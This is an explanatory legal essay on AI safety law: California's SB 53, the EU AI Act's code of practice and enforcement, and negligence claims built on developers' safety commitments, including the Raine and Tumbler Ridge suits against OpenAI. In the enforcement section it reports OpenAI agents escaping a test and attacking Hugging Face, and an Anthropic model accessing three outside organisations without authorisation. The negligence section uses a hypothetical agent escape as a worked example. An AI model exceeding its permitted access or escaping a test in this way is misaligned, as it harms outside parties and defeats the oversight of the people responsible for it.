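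Some parts of SB 53 face greater constitutional risk than others. A state may punish false commercial statements, so the ban on misleading claims would probably survive even if a court struck down the duty to publish a framework. The duty to comply with a framework is easier to undermine, because a developer that no longer had to write one could withdraw it and would then have nothing to comply with. Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies discussed most here, are not obvious challengers, since Anthropic endorsed the bill and OpenAI says it complies.

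### Federal pre-emption

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule lawyers call pre-emption. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, he defended state action partly by citing the absence of "a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That absence is also the state's best legal answer to pre-emption, because no federal statute on frontier safety exists for SB 53 to conflict with.

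President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In an executive order of December 2025, he told the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. The order's theory is that if a state law makes a model's answer less accurate, the answer could deceive the person who asked the question. The FTC proposed a policy statement in July 2026.

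Whatever its merits against other statutes, that theory is a poor fit for SB 53, which contains no rule about what a model may tell its users. The act requires a company to publish its safety practices and describe them truthfully, and since the 1990s the FTC has brought cases against companies that misdescribed their practices. A policy statement also lacks the force of law, so a judge would consider the FTC's view but decide the question independently. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's view that its drug-labelling rules displaced state injury claims.

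Congress is a much greater threat to the state laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended legislation that would pre-empt them, and Gallagher notes that it did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place. The effect would depend on the wording. If Congress overrode only AI-specific laws, states could no longer use SB 53 or the RAISE Act to require developers to have a framework. General consumer statutes such as the Unfair Competition Law would probably survive, so a state could still sue a developer for lying about its framework.

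## How European law treats codes of practice and technical standards

Under California's SB 53, each large developer must follow a framework it wrote itself. The European Union's AI Act instead imposes the same general duties on every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, and a shared code of practice supplies much of the detail.

The act calls such a company a provider. Every provider must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a copyright policy, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. The act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53.

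These duties do not specify, for example, who must run the tests or how quickly a provider must report an incident. Independent experts wrote the code to fill such gaps, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission, the EU's executive, received the final text in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which concerns only models with systemic risk. In that chapter, signatories promise to write a safety framework, to have independent outsiders evaluate their models in most cases, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

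### What signing changes

The European Commission's *Article 53* allows providers to "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance. *Article 55* applies the same rule to the extra duties for models with systemic risk. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

Signing therefore changes how a company proves that it obeyed the act, but not its duties under the act. A company cannot be fined merely for breaking the code. The Commission would have to show that the broken promise also breached the act, which makes the code weaker in this respect than a framework under SB 53.

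The benefits to signatories are mostly practical. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) predicts that they will face fewer audits and simpler requests for information, while companies that don't sign will need gap analyses, independent evaluations and extensive documentation. But signing also weakens some of the arguments a company could make in its defence. For example, a signatory that promised to report a breach within five days would struggle to argue that reporting it after three weeks was prompt.

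The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, must regularly monitor whether signatories achieve the code's objectives. Under the original Article 56, the Commission could also approve a code through an implementing act and give it general validity throughout the EU. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since July, removed that power. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publishes the result. Article 53 still refers to an "approved" code, but according to the preamble to the Omnibus, providers can rely on one the Commission has assessed as adequate. The code for general-purpose models passed that assessment in August 2025.

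### Why a harmonised standard is worth more

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a recognised European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators must accept that the company meets the legal duties the standard covers unless they prove otherwise.

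Suppose a standard required 200 hours of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and a provider completed them. To win, the Commission would have to prove that the provider breached the act despite following the standard, or challenge the standard itself. Arguing that a careful company would have run 300 hours would not be enough. If the requirement came from a code instead, the provider would have good evidence of compliance, but the Commission could weigh it against other evidence and disagree. The preamble to the Omnibus states that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant the presumption.

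| What the provider follows | Effect on proof | Available to frontier developers now |
|---|---|---|
| A harmonised standard | The Commission must presume compliance with the duties covered, unless it proves otherwise | No |
| A code assessed as adequate | The provider can use adherence as evidence, without a presumption | Yes |
| Its own methods | The provider must show that they are adequate | Yes |

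The presumption has limits in private disputes. James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, bought crushed rock for a youth centre in Dublin, and pyrite in the rock made it swell and crack the building. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that the harmonised standard for the rock was part of EU law, but that the presumption attached to it did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the rock was fit for purpose under the contract of sale. A corporate customer suing an AI developer over a defective model could likewise argue that the presumption does not bind the court.

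This is still theoretical for frontier developers, because no harmonised standard exists for general-purpose models. The standards for high-risk AI systems, which a different part of the act regulates, were so delayed that the Omnibus postponed the main rules on those systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028. The code was meant to be a temporary substitute for a standard, but it may be needed for years.

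### Who signed

In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories. The best-known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, so the list has shrunk, but it still includes every signatory she named.

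xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It must therefore prove by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign at all, claiming that the code restricts innovation and goes beyond what the act requires. The list also includes none of the major Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. All of these companies still have to obey the act if they put models on the EU market.

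### One breach by two companies

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each release a model with systemic risk in the EU in September 2026. Alder signed the whole code and Birch refused. Both tested their models only in-house, and users soon find that they can easily get either model to help with cyberattacks. None of the code's exceptions applies, so Alder has broken its promise to use outside evaluators, a promise Birch never made.

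The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, would probably begin by talking to both companies. The European Commission describes technical compliance dialogues as its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If the dialogues fail, the office can send a formal request for information. Alder would have to admit that it has no outside evaluation to provide. Birch would have to explain from scratch why its in-house testing reflected the state of the art, and the office would almost certainly compare its methods with the code anyway. The Commission can fine either company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

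If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the office. The panel can issue such an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. At this stage, either company risks a fine if it refuses access, whether or not it has signed the code.

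If the evaluation confirms that the safeguards are weak, the Commission can ask a company to comply with its duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model under *Article 93* of the AI Act. Before the Commission does so, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue, in which Alder might offer to bring in outside evaluators before every release. The Commission could make that commitment binding by decision and close the case. It could accept the same offer from Birch, which would then have a stricter duty than if it had only signed the code.

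EU competition law allows the Commission to fine a company for breaking a binding commitment. Microsoft made such a commitment in 2009 to offer Windows users a choice of browsers, failed to show the choice to about 15 million of them, and was fined €561 million in 2013. The AI Act is less clear about whether a company can be fined for breaking a commitment. It expressly allows fines for ignoring a measure the Commission requested, but a company could argue that a commitment it offered is not such a measure. If that argument succeeded, the Commission would have to reopen the original breach.

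Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Negligence would be easier to prove against Alder because it had agreed in writing that outside evaluation was the right practice.

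Article 101 requires the Commission to consider commitments made in codes of practice when it sets a fine, but does not specify whether they should raise or lower it. The likely purpose is to reward companies for signing. Birch can't ask for a reduction on this basis. Alder could reasonably ask for one if it kept its other promises, though it has a weak claim to credit for the one it broke.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's General Court and appeal from there to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. This review can be slow, but courts do overturn fines. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in a competition case in 2009, the General Court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment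 in 2024.

Birch would argue on appeal that good in-house testing satisfies the act, which does not expressly require outside testers. Alder can make the same argument, because the code is not law, but it would have difficulty explaining why it had promised something different.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. They apply from 2 August 2027 to models that were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 (Hill 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

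The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and gives their title as "Simple request for information". Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, but described the subject as safety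 and security. Mondaq's account is more detailed and probably more accurate.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, discussed the AI Office's safety requests to OpenAI and Anthropic at a summit in Dublin in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the requests concern the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had already found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. A system card or incident report that satisfies customers and journalists may therefore not satisfy a regulator that can demand more.

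The Commission is also preparing to check developers' claims itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission is building secure environments to test the most advanced models and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Virkkunen convened the scientific panel on 9 October to discuss the incidents. The panel has 60 members, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

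It is unclear whether the act covers these incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute its reach. The act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the OpenAI agents were in a test. A Commission official told reporters that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* suggested that this broad interpretation could lead to the first court battles between the Commission and the companies.

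The official's theory looks vulnerable because the act defines placing a model on the market as supplying it commercially, and a model that breaks out of a test and attacks another company isn't being supplied to anyone. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of their models, as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. OpenAI and Anthropic could reply that this duty covers the development only of models they go on to sell, but that wouldn't help them if the agents ran on a model already on sale in the EU.

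Legal and press coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no finding that either company broke the act and no fine against any provider.

### When breaking a code misleads consumers

A promise in a code can also matter under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the closest European equivalent to the FTC's rule on deception. The directive governs how businesses treat consumers, and national authorities and courts enforce it.

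Article 6(2)(b) of the directive deals specifically with codes of conduct. A business misleads consumers if it breaks a commitment in a code that it has undertaken to follow, provided that:

- the commitment is firm and verifiable, not merely aspirational
- the business has indicated, in marketing or selling to consumers, that the code binds it
- the breach is likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, such as buying a subscription

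If Alder states on its subscription page that it abides by the EU code, its promise of outside evaluation probably meets the first two conditions. Its promise in the same code to promote a "healthy risk culture" is too vague to meet the first. The third condition raises the same difficulty as materiality in American law. If Alder signed the code but never mentioned it to consumers, this rule would not apply.

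Alder could also deny that the AI code is a "code of conduct". The directive defines a code of conduct as an agreement or set of rules, not imposed by a member state's law, that governs the behaviour of businesses that undertake to follow it. The AI code fits this definition fairly well. Alder might reply that it only chose a convenient way to prove compliance with the act, but its subscription page would undermine that argument.

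A framework that one company writes for itself probably isn't a code of conduct. However, the directive separately forbids misleading consumers about the extent of a business's commitments, so a false claim about a private framework can still break the law. Making the claim in good faith is unlikely to be a defence. In 2013 the Court of Justice considered an Austrian travel agency that had advertised exclusive access to certain hotels. The hotels had guaranteed this, then broke the guarantee without the agency's knowledge. The Court held that the advertising could be unfair even though the agency had taken proper care.

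The directive also blacklists some practices as always unfair, whatever their effect on consumers. A business may not falsely claim to have signed a code, display a trust mark without authorisation, or falsely claim that a public or private body has approved its product. A developer that holds no certificate cannot advertise one, and signing the code would not entitle Alder to call its model "EU-approved". If xAI told consumers only that it had signed the code, they might reasonably think it had signed all three chapters.

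Since 27 September 2026, European law has required a business that makes a claim about its future environmental performance to have a detailed and realistic plan with measurable targets, which an independent expert checks regularly. No such rule exists for AI safety, so a developer that publishes no plan can still tell Europeans that it aims to make AI safe, unless the claim misleads them in some other way.

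National authorities can impose fines, and in coordinated cross-border cases the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the business's turnover in the countries concerned. Consumers can also seek compensation, a price reduction or an end to the contract, though the EU Product Liability Directive is a better fit for people injured by defective software. The 2005 directive doesn't protect business customers, who provide much of some frontier developers' revenue.

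### Do codes let companies write their own law?

Critics of codes of practice object that the companies with the most to lose help decide what the law requires of them. Developers commented on the drafts of the AI code and attended separate workshops with the drafters. The signatories have since set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code coherently, so they can also influence how the office interprets it. And because the code draws on existing industry practice, it may repeat that practice's omissions. ALLAI complains that best practice in AI safety often treats the subject as purely technical when it also has ethical, legal and social sides.

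Defenders answer that companies took part in the drafting but did not control it. The AI Office chose the chairs partly for their independence, including their lack of financial interests, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Hill put the number of participants at nearly 1,000. Meta's refusal to sign is some evidence that the code goes further than some developers wanted. Drafting such a code without technical advice from developers is also hard, because few people outside these companies have tested a frontier model with internal access.

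The better reply is that the code has little legal force. Elected legislators wrote the duties in the act, and the Commission can find that a company breached them even if it fully followed the code. A weak code would therefore do less damage than a weak framework under SB 53. But this reply depends on the AI Office's willingness to look beyond the code. If the office has too few staff to do more than check whether signatories keep their promises, following the code will be enough in practice. The Commission has already said that, for its separate code on labelling AI-generated content, enforcement will focus on monitoring adherence.

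The Omnibus made the criticism slightly stronger, because the Commission now assesses a code itself after taking the AI Board's opinion into account. Approving a code by implementing act would have required a committee of member states to examine it. The criticism applies much more strongly to harmonised standards. Private standards bodies write them, companies supply many of the experts, and anyone who follows them gets the presumption of conformity. Until recently, people often had to pay to read them. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required the Commission to disclose the harmonised standards that two non-profit groups had requested, partly because such standards form part of EU law.

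## Safety commitments as evidence of reasonable care

A fine under SB 53 or the AI Act goes to a government, not to people injured by an AI model. In the United States, injured people often seek compensation by suing for negligence. They must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that the developer fell below the standard of care (what a reasonable firm would have done), and that this failure caused the injury.

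A published safety commitment can help plaintiffs suing a developer in three ways. It is evidence of which precautions the developer thought reasonable, and it may prove that the developer foresaw the danger. Occasionally it creates the duty of care, because someone who volunteers to protect other people may be legally required to do so carefully.

### Common practice and company rules

Since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), common practice has been evidence of reasonable care but has not settled the matter. In 1928 the T.J. Hooper and another tug lost barges full of coal in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so the captains missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners of the time did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A developer therefore can't win just by showing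 that its competitors also release models after a week of testing.

Courts treat a company's own rules in much the same way. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), where a police car crashed on its way to an emergency, the California Supreme Court held that a jury could consider the police department's rules on emergency driving. An organisation that writes a safety rule has presumably judged the precaution practical. But the rule does not fix the standard of care, because it may be stricter or laxer than reasonable care requires. A company can therefore break its own rule without being negligent, or follow it and still be negligent. If a developer offers a certificate as proof of care, a court should likewise treat it as relevant but not conclusive.

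New York gives companies more protection. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a man returning to his seat in the dark fell on another audience member. The opera house's own guidelines required ushers to escort people in that situation. The state's highest court held that the guidelines required more than the law did, so breaking them was not negligence. A developer sued in New York would argue that its safety framework also goes beyond the law, and the parties would then have to dispute how much care the law requires from an industry with few settled practices.

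SB 53 may give some frameworks more force in California. California courts presume that a company was negligent if it injures someone by breaking a statute meant to prevent that kind of injury to that kind of person. Since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their official frameworks, an injured person could argue that skipping a promised safeguard triggers the presumption. No court has accepted this argument, and it would probably work only for the catastrophes that the act addresses, not for the death of a single user.

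### Pricing a skipped safeguard

Hand later expressed the idea of reasonable care as a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand wrote that whether the owner should have kept someone on board depended on three things: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if:

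B < P × L

Suppose that a developer's framework promises that engineers will watch its agent tests around the clock, but the developer has them watch only during office hours. A night shift would cost $3 million a year. With no night shift, there is a 2% chance each year that an agent escapes and does $400 million of damage to other people. A night shift would cut that chance to 0.5%. The relevant probability is the reduction, 1.5 percentage points:

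0.015 × $400 million = $6 million

The night shift would have prevented $6 million of expected damage at a cost of $3 million, so the developer was negligent. If the night engineers would have caught fewer escapes, reducing the chance only to 1.5%, the shift would have prevented only $2 million of expected damage. Skipping it would then have been reasonable, even though the developer had promised it.

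A developer's safety commitment affects what it can argue about the burden of a precaution and the probability and severity of harm, although the commitment itself is not part of the negligence formula. A company that publicly committed to a night shift will struggle to claim that the burden was unbearable, unless its circumstances changed. Its system cards may contain its own estimates of how often agents misbehave, and its definitions of danger thresholds describe how severe it thought the harm could be.

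The formula is least useful for the catastrophes that safety frameworks were written to prevent. If the $3 million night shift reduces the probability of a $1 trillion disaster by one in a million, it saves an expected $1 million and isn't worth the cost. If the reduction is one in 100,000, it saves an expected $10 million and the developer was careless to leave it out. Nobody can currently measure the difference between those two probabilities. Jurors rarely see a calculation like this. The judge asks them what a reasonably careful company would have done, and they can understand a written promise much more easily than a disputed probability.

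### Proof that the developer saw the danger

A defendant is normally liable only for the general kind of harm that it could have foreseen. A framework or other published warning makes foreseeability easier to prove, as in California's nuisance claim. The developer can still deny that it had reason to expect an attack involving this particular model, and a system card with reassuring test results would support that denial.

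Foresight also affects how much the defendant pays. California allows punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the victim, if the plaintiff proves by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant consciously disregarded other people's safety. An internal record that a company considered a precaution and rejected it can therefore be more useful to a plaintiff than any published promise.

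### When volunteering creates a duty

American law generally does not require people to protect strangers, but it makes an exception for voluntary undertakings. The US Coast Guard had no obligation to run a lighthouse, but the Supreme Court held in *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955) that once it did so and sailors relied on the light, it had to take reasonable care to keep the light working or warn them that it was out.

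The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, sets out the exception in two sections. Section 323 covers someone who undertakes to provide a service that he should recognise as necessary to protect another person. He is liable for physical harm caused by his carelessness if the carelessness increased the risk or the other person relied on the undertaking. Section 324A extends this liability to harm to third parties if the carelessness increased the risk, if he took over a duty that someone else owed to the victim, or if the victim or the person receiving the service relied on the undertaking.

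These conditions exclude many claims about AI. A developer that promises a test and skips it has usually left the public no worse off than if it had promised nothing, so it has not increased the risk in the required sense. Members of the public who have never read a safety framework have not relied on it. The sections also cover only physical harm, meaning bodily injury or property damage, so a company could not use them to recover the cost of investigating a break-in by an AI agent.

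The most promising case would involve a business customer. Suppose a hospital plans to test a chatbot for dangerous medical advice, then cancels its tests because the developer has undertaken to run them. If the developer runs them carelessly and the chatbot's advice injures a patient, the patient can point to the hospital's reliance. The developer would reply that it undertook only to test for cyberattacks and biological weapons. California courts look closely at the scope of an undertaking. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which had researched silicone's safety for the implants' manufacturer. The California Supreme Court held that this research had not made Dow Chemical responsible for the implants' safety.

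### Vedanta and the parent company's policies

A similar problem arises in English law, mostly in cases about parent companies. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe*, 1,826 Zambian villagers alleged that a copper mine had polluted the water they used for drinking and farming. A Zambian subsidiary ran the mine, but the villagers also sued its British parent, Vedanta, in England. They relied partly on Vedanta's published policies, which set environmental standards for the whole group and described how the parent oversaw its subsidiaries.

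The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the villagers had an arguable case against Vedanta. Lord Briggs explained that a parent company does not owe a duty to outsiders simply because it owns a subsidiary. It may owe one if its group-wide policies contain harmful errors, if it takes active steps to make the subsidiary follow them, or if it publicly claims to supervise the subsidiary but does not. Under the third ground, a company can be liable for neglecting a responsibility that it only said it had accepted.

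The decision was about whether the case could go ahead in England. Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability, so no court decided whether it owed the duty or had broken it.

*Vedanta* doesn't bind American courts, but plaintiffs in the United States are already similarly linking OpenAI's nonprofit parent to its safety documents. The Florida Attorney General, whose suit includes negligence counts, alleges that the parent publishes the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. If a court followed Lord Briggs's reasoning, the parent could not avoid responsibility just by pointing out that a subsidiary sells ChatGPT. The plaintiffs would still need to show that the parent supervised the subsidiary's safety work or had publicly claimed to.

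### Do voluntary standards already have legal force?

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary safety guidance can help establish what reasonable care requires. Their main example is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In its supplement on generative AI, NIST suggests planning how to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. Kierans and colleagues reason that *The T.J. Hooper* lets courts demand reasonable practice even where it isn't common, that NIST's recommendations are presumably reasonable, and that developers have acknowledged catastrophic risks. They conclude that many AI companies appear to be breaching a duty of care already by having no public plan of this kind.

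American courts often let juries consider voluntary industry standards, which are more persuasive when the developer has publicly endorsed them. Kierans and colleagues accept that such standards are "not automatically binding".

*The T.J. Hooper* does not fully support the argument that reasonable care requires every action NIST's framework suggests. Judge Learned Hand decided that an industry's habits do not excuse carelessness, but he did not decide that a voluntary standard defines care. Under his reasoning, a developer could follow the framework completely and still be negligent. NIST also tells companies to use the framework as best suits their needs, which makes it difficult to treat every suggested action as a minimum. The companies' endorsement is also weaker than the argument requires. In their 2023 pledge to the White House, developers named the framework as an example of a forum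 for developing and adopting shared standards, but they did not promise to carry out each suggestion.

Causation is a larger problem. No one can sue a developer merely for lacking a plan to halt development. If someone dies after following a chatbot's bad advice, the family would have to show that such a plan would have prevented the death. They are unlikely to succeed if nobody at the company would have considered the risk catastrophic.

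The factual premise is also out of date for the best-known developers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework now specifies when the company must halt development, so a claimant would ask whether OpenAI followed its plan rather than whether it had one. This strengthens the argument of *Catastrophic Liability*, because the developer would have chosen the precaution itself.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) reported that they amended their complaint on 22 October to add allegations about changes to OpenAI's published rules.

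In Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025), those rules are the centre of the case:

- In guidelines from July 2022, OpenAI listed self-harm among the kinds of inappropriate content that ChatGPT should refuse to provide.
- In the Model Spec of May 2024, it told the model to give users who raised mental health a space to feel heard, and not to "change or quit the conversation".
- In February 2025 it left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and dealt with it in a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

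The Raines mainly argue that these later rules were themselves dangerous and that ChatGPT followed them, rather than that OpenAI broke them. On this theory, compliance with a published policy is part of the plaintiff's case, and the older policy is evidence that a safer design was practical. The Raines add that OpenAI still made its models refuse requests for copyrighted material. One of their lawyers, Jay Edelson, told TIME that relaxing the safeguards was an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement".

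The texts of OpenAI's policies give it some good answers to the Raines' claims. The 2022 guidelines defined self-harm content as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which arguably never covered a distressed person asking for help. The February 2025 Model Spec still barred the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm and instructed it to offer crisis resources. The Raines respond that an instruction never to leave the conversation undermined the other instructions. They also give two different dates for the end of the refusal rule, May 2024 and February 2025. The date affects causation because Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, between those dates.

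Like Florida, the parents allege that OpenAI rushed the evaluations that its Preparedness Framework required for GPT-4o. This is weaker evidence in their case than it looks because, as they acknowledge, the preparedness team evaluates catastrophic risks. Several more months of testing for those risks might not have revealed how the model would talk to a suicidal teenager.

The system card that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025 gives the Raines better evidence. It reports how GPT-4o performed in conversations with several turns. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly in 73.5% of these tests, compared with 100% in tests with a single question. The Raines infer that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions, although it designed the model for long conversations. If they are right, they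 can argue that a more realistic test was available and would have exposed the problem. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, without ending the conversations or alerting anyone. Unlike a general policy, those flags would show that OpenAI knew of the danger to Adam in particular.

After the amendment, OpenAI told the press that it continually refines its systems to protect users, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*. In its November 2025 answer to the court, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had violated its terms of use, which barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and banned its use for self-harm. OpenAI therefore relies on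 its published policies too. But such rules protect users only if the company enforces them, and the Raines allege that OpenAI did not check ages.

### The Tumbler Ridge suits

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for conversations about gun violence. OpenAI closed the account without telling the police, and the shooter opened another.

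Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reported on 30 more suits in September from students, teachers and a principal. British Columbia's government and the local school district sued on 21 September. They accuse OpenAI of negligence, "aiding and abetting a mass shooting" and selling a defective product, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*.

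The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The September suits also allege that the company's public relations and policy team overruled the investigators. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond that this was false and that the team's head, Chris Lehane, had no part in the decision. OpenAI says the account did not meet its threshold for contacting the police. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

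The province relies on two published documents. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* reported that the province criticises the Model Spec for telling ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" and for lacking a "red line" against violence until December 2025. The province also cites OpenAI's privacy policy, which allowed the company to share personal data with authorities to protect the public. The policy contains no promise to call the police, but it weakens one of OpenAI's explanations, that it was respecting the shooter's privacy, because OpenAI had told users it might share their data in such cases.

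OpenAI's threshold is a company rule, so following it would not settle whether the company took reasonable care. After the first suits, OpenAI stated publicly that it notifies the police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". If that was also the rule in June 2025, the parties could agree that the threat was credible but dispute whether it was imminent, since the attack came eight months later. A jury could also decide that a reasonable company would notify the police of a threat of murder before it became imminent.

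Before a jury can consider any of this, the plaintiffs must show that OpenAI owed them a duty. OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss in September, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) described a further request in November covering all 41 suits. OpenAI and Altman argue there that:

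- they had no duty to warn the police
- the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot
- ChatGPT is an online service and not a product

The argument about duty is the most serious for a negligence claim. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone may have to take steps to protect that person. One of the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs invoked this duty in October, and OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. A California statute also limits the duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. OpenAI says that none of the more than 10,000 messages on the account mentioned the school, which would help its defense even if a court compared ChatGPT to a therapist.

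The plaintiffs could instead try the rule on voluntary undertakings, because OpenAI chose to monitor conversations and have people review the worst ones. But they would need to show that the review increased the danger or that somebody relied on it. OpenAI did not publish its statement about notifying the police until after the shooting, so the victims cannot have relied on it. A better argument is that ChatGPT itself encouraged the violence, because a company that helps to create a danger owes a duty of care under ordinary principles, even without a special relationship or promise.

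Much of the negligence claim would survive the other two defences. A company can be negligent in providing a service even if the service isn't a product, and deciding not to call the police is not obviously speech. Infobae reported in November that on 17 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley would hear OpenAI's separate request to move the litigation to British Columbia. As of that report, she had not ruled on whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty.

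### Improvements made after an accident

Federal courts, like California's, generally bar plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove fault. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence excludes evidence of later measures that would have made the injury less likely when a plaintiff offers it to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. A plaintiff can still use the evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it.

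California's state courts have a narrower rule. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court let a jury hear that a vehicle manufacturer had later switched to a stronger metal for its gearboxes. It held that the state's exclusion of such evidence covers negligence but not strict liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took care. The Raines sued in state court before OpenAI introduced parental controls, so they could use the controls to support their strict liability claims, though not to prove negligence. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are in federal court, where Rule 407 covers both kinds of claim.

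Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the injury. OpenAI added its red line against violence in December 2025, after it had closed the shooter's first account but two months before the attack, so the rule does not exclude the red line. OpenAI's statement about notifying the police came after the attack. If OpenAI was announcing a new policy, the rule probably bars the plaintiffs from using the statement to prove fault, but if it was describing what it had always done, they can use it.

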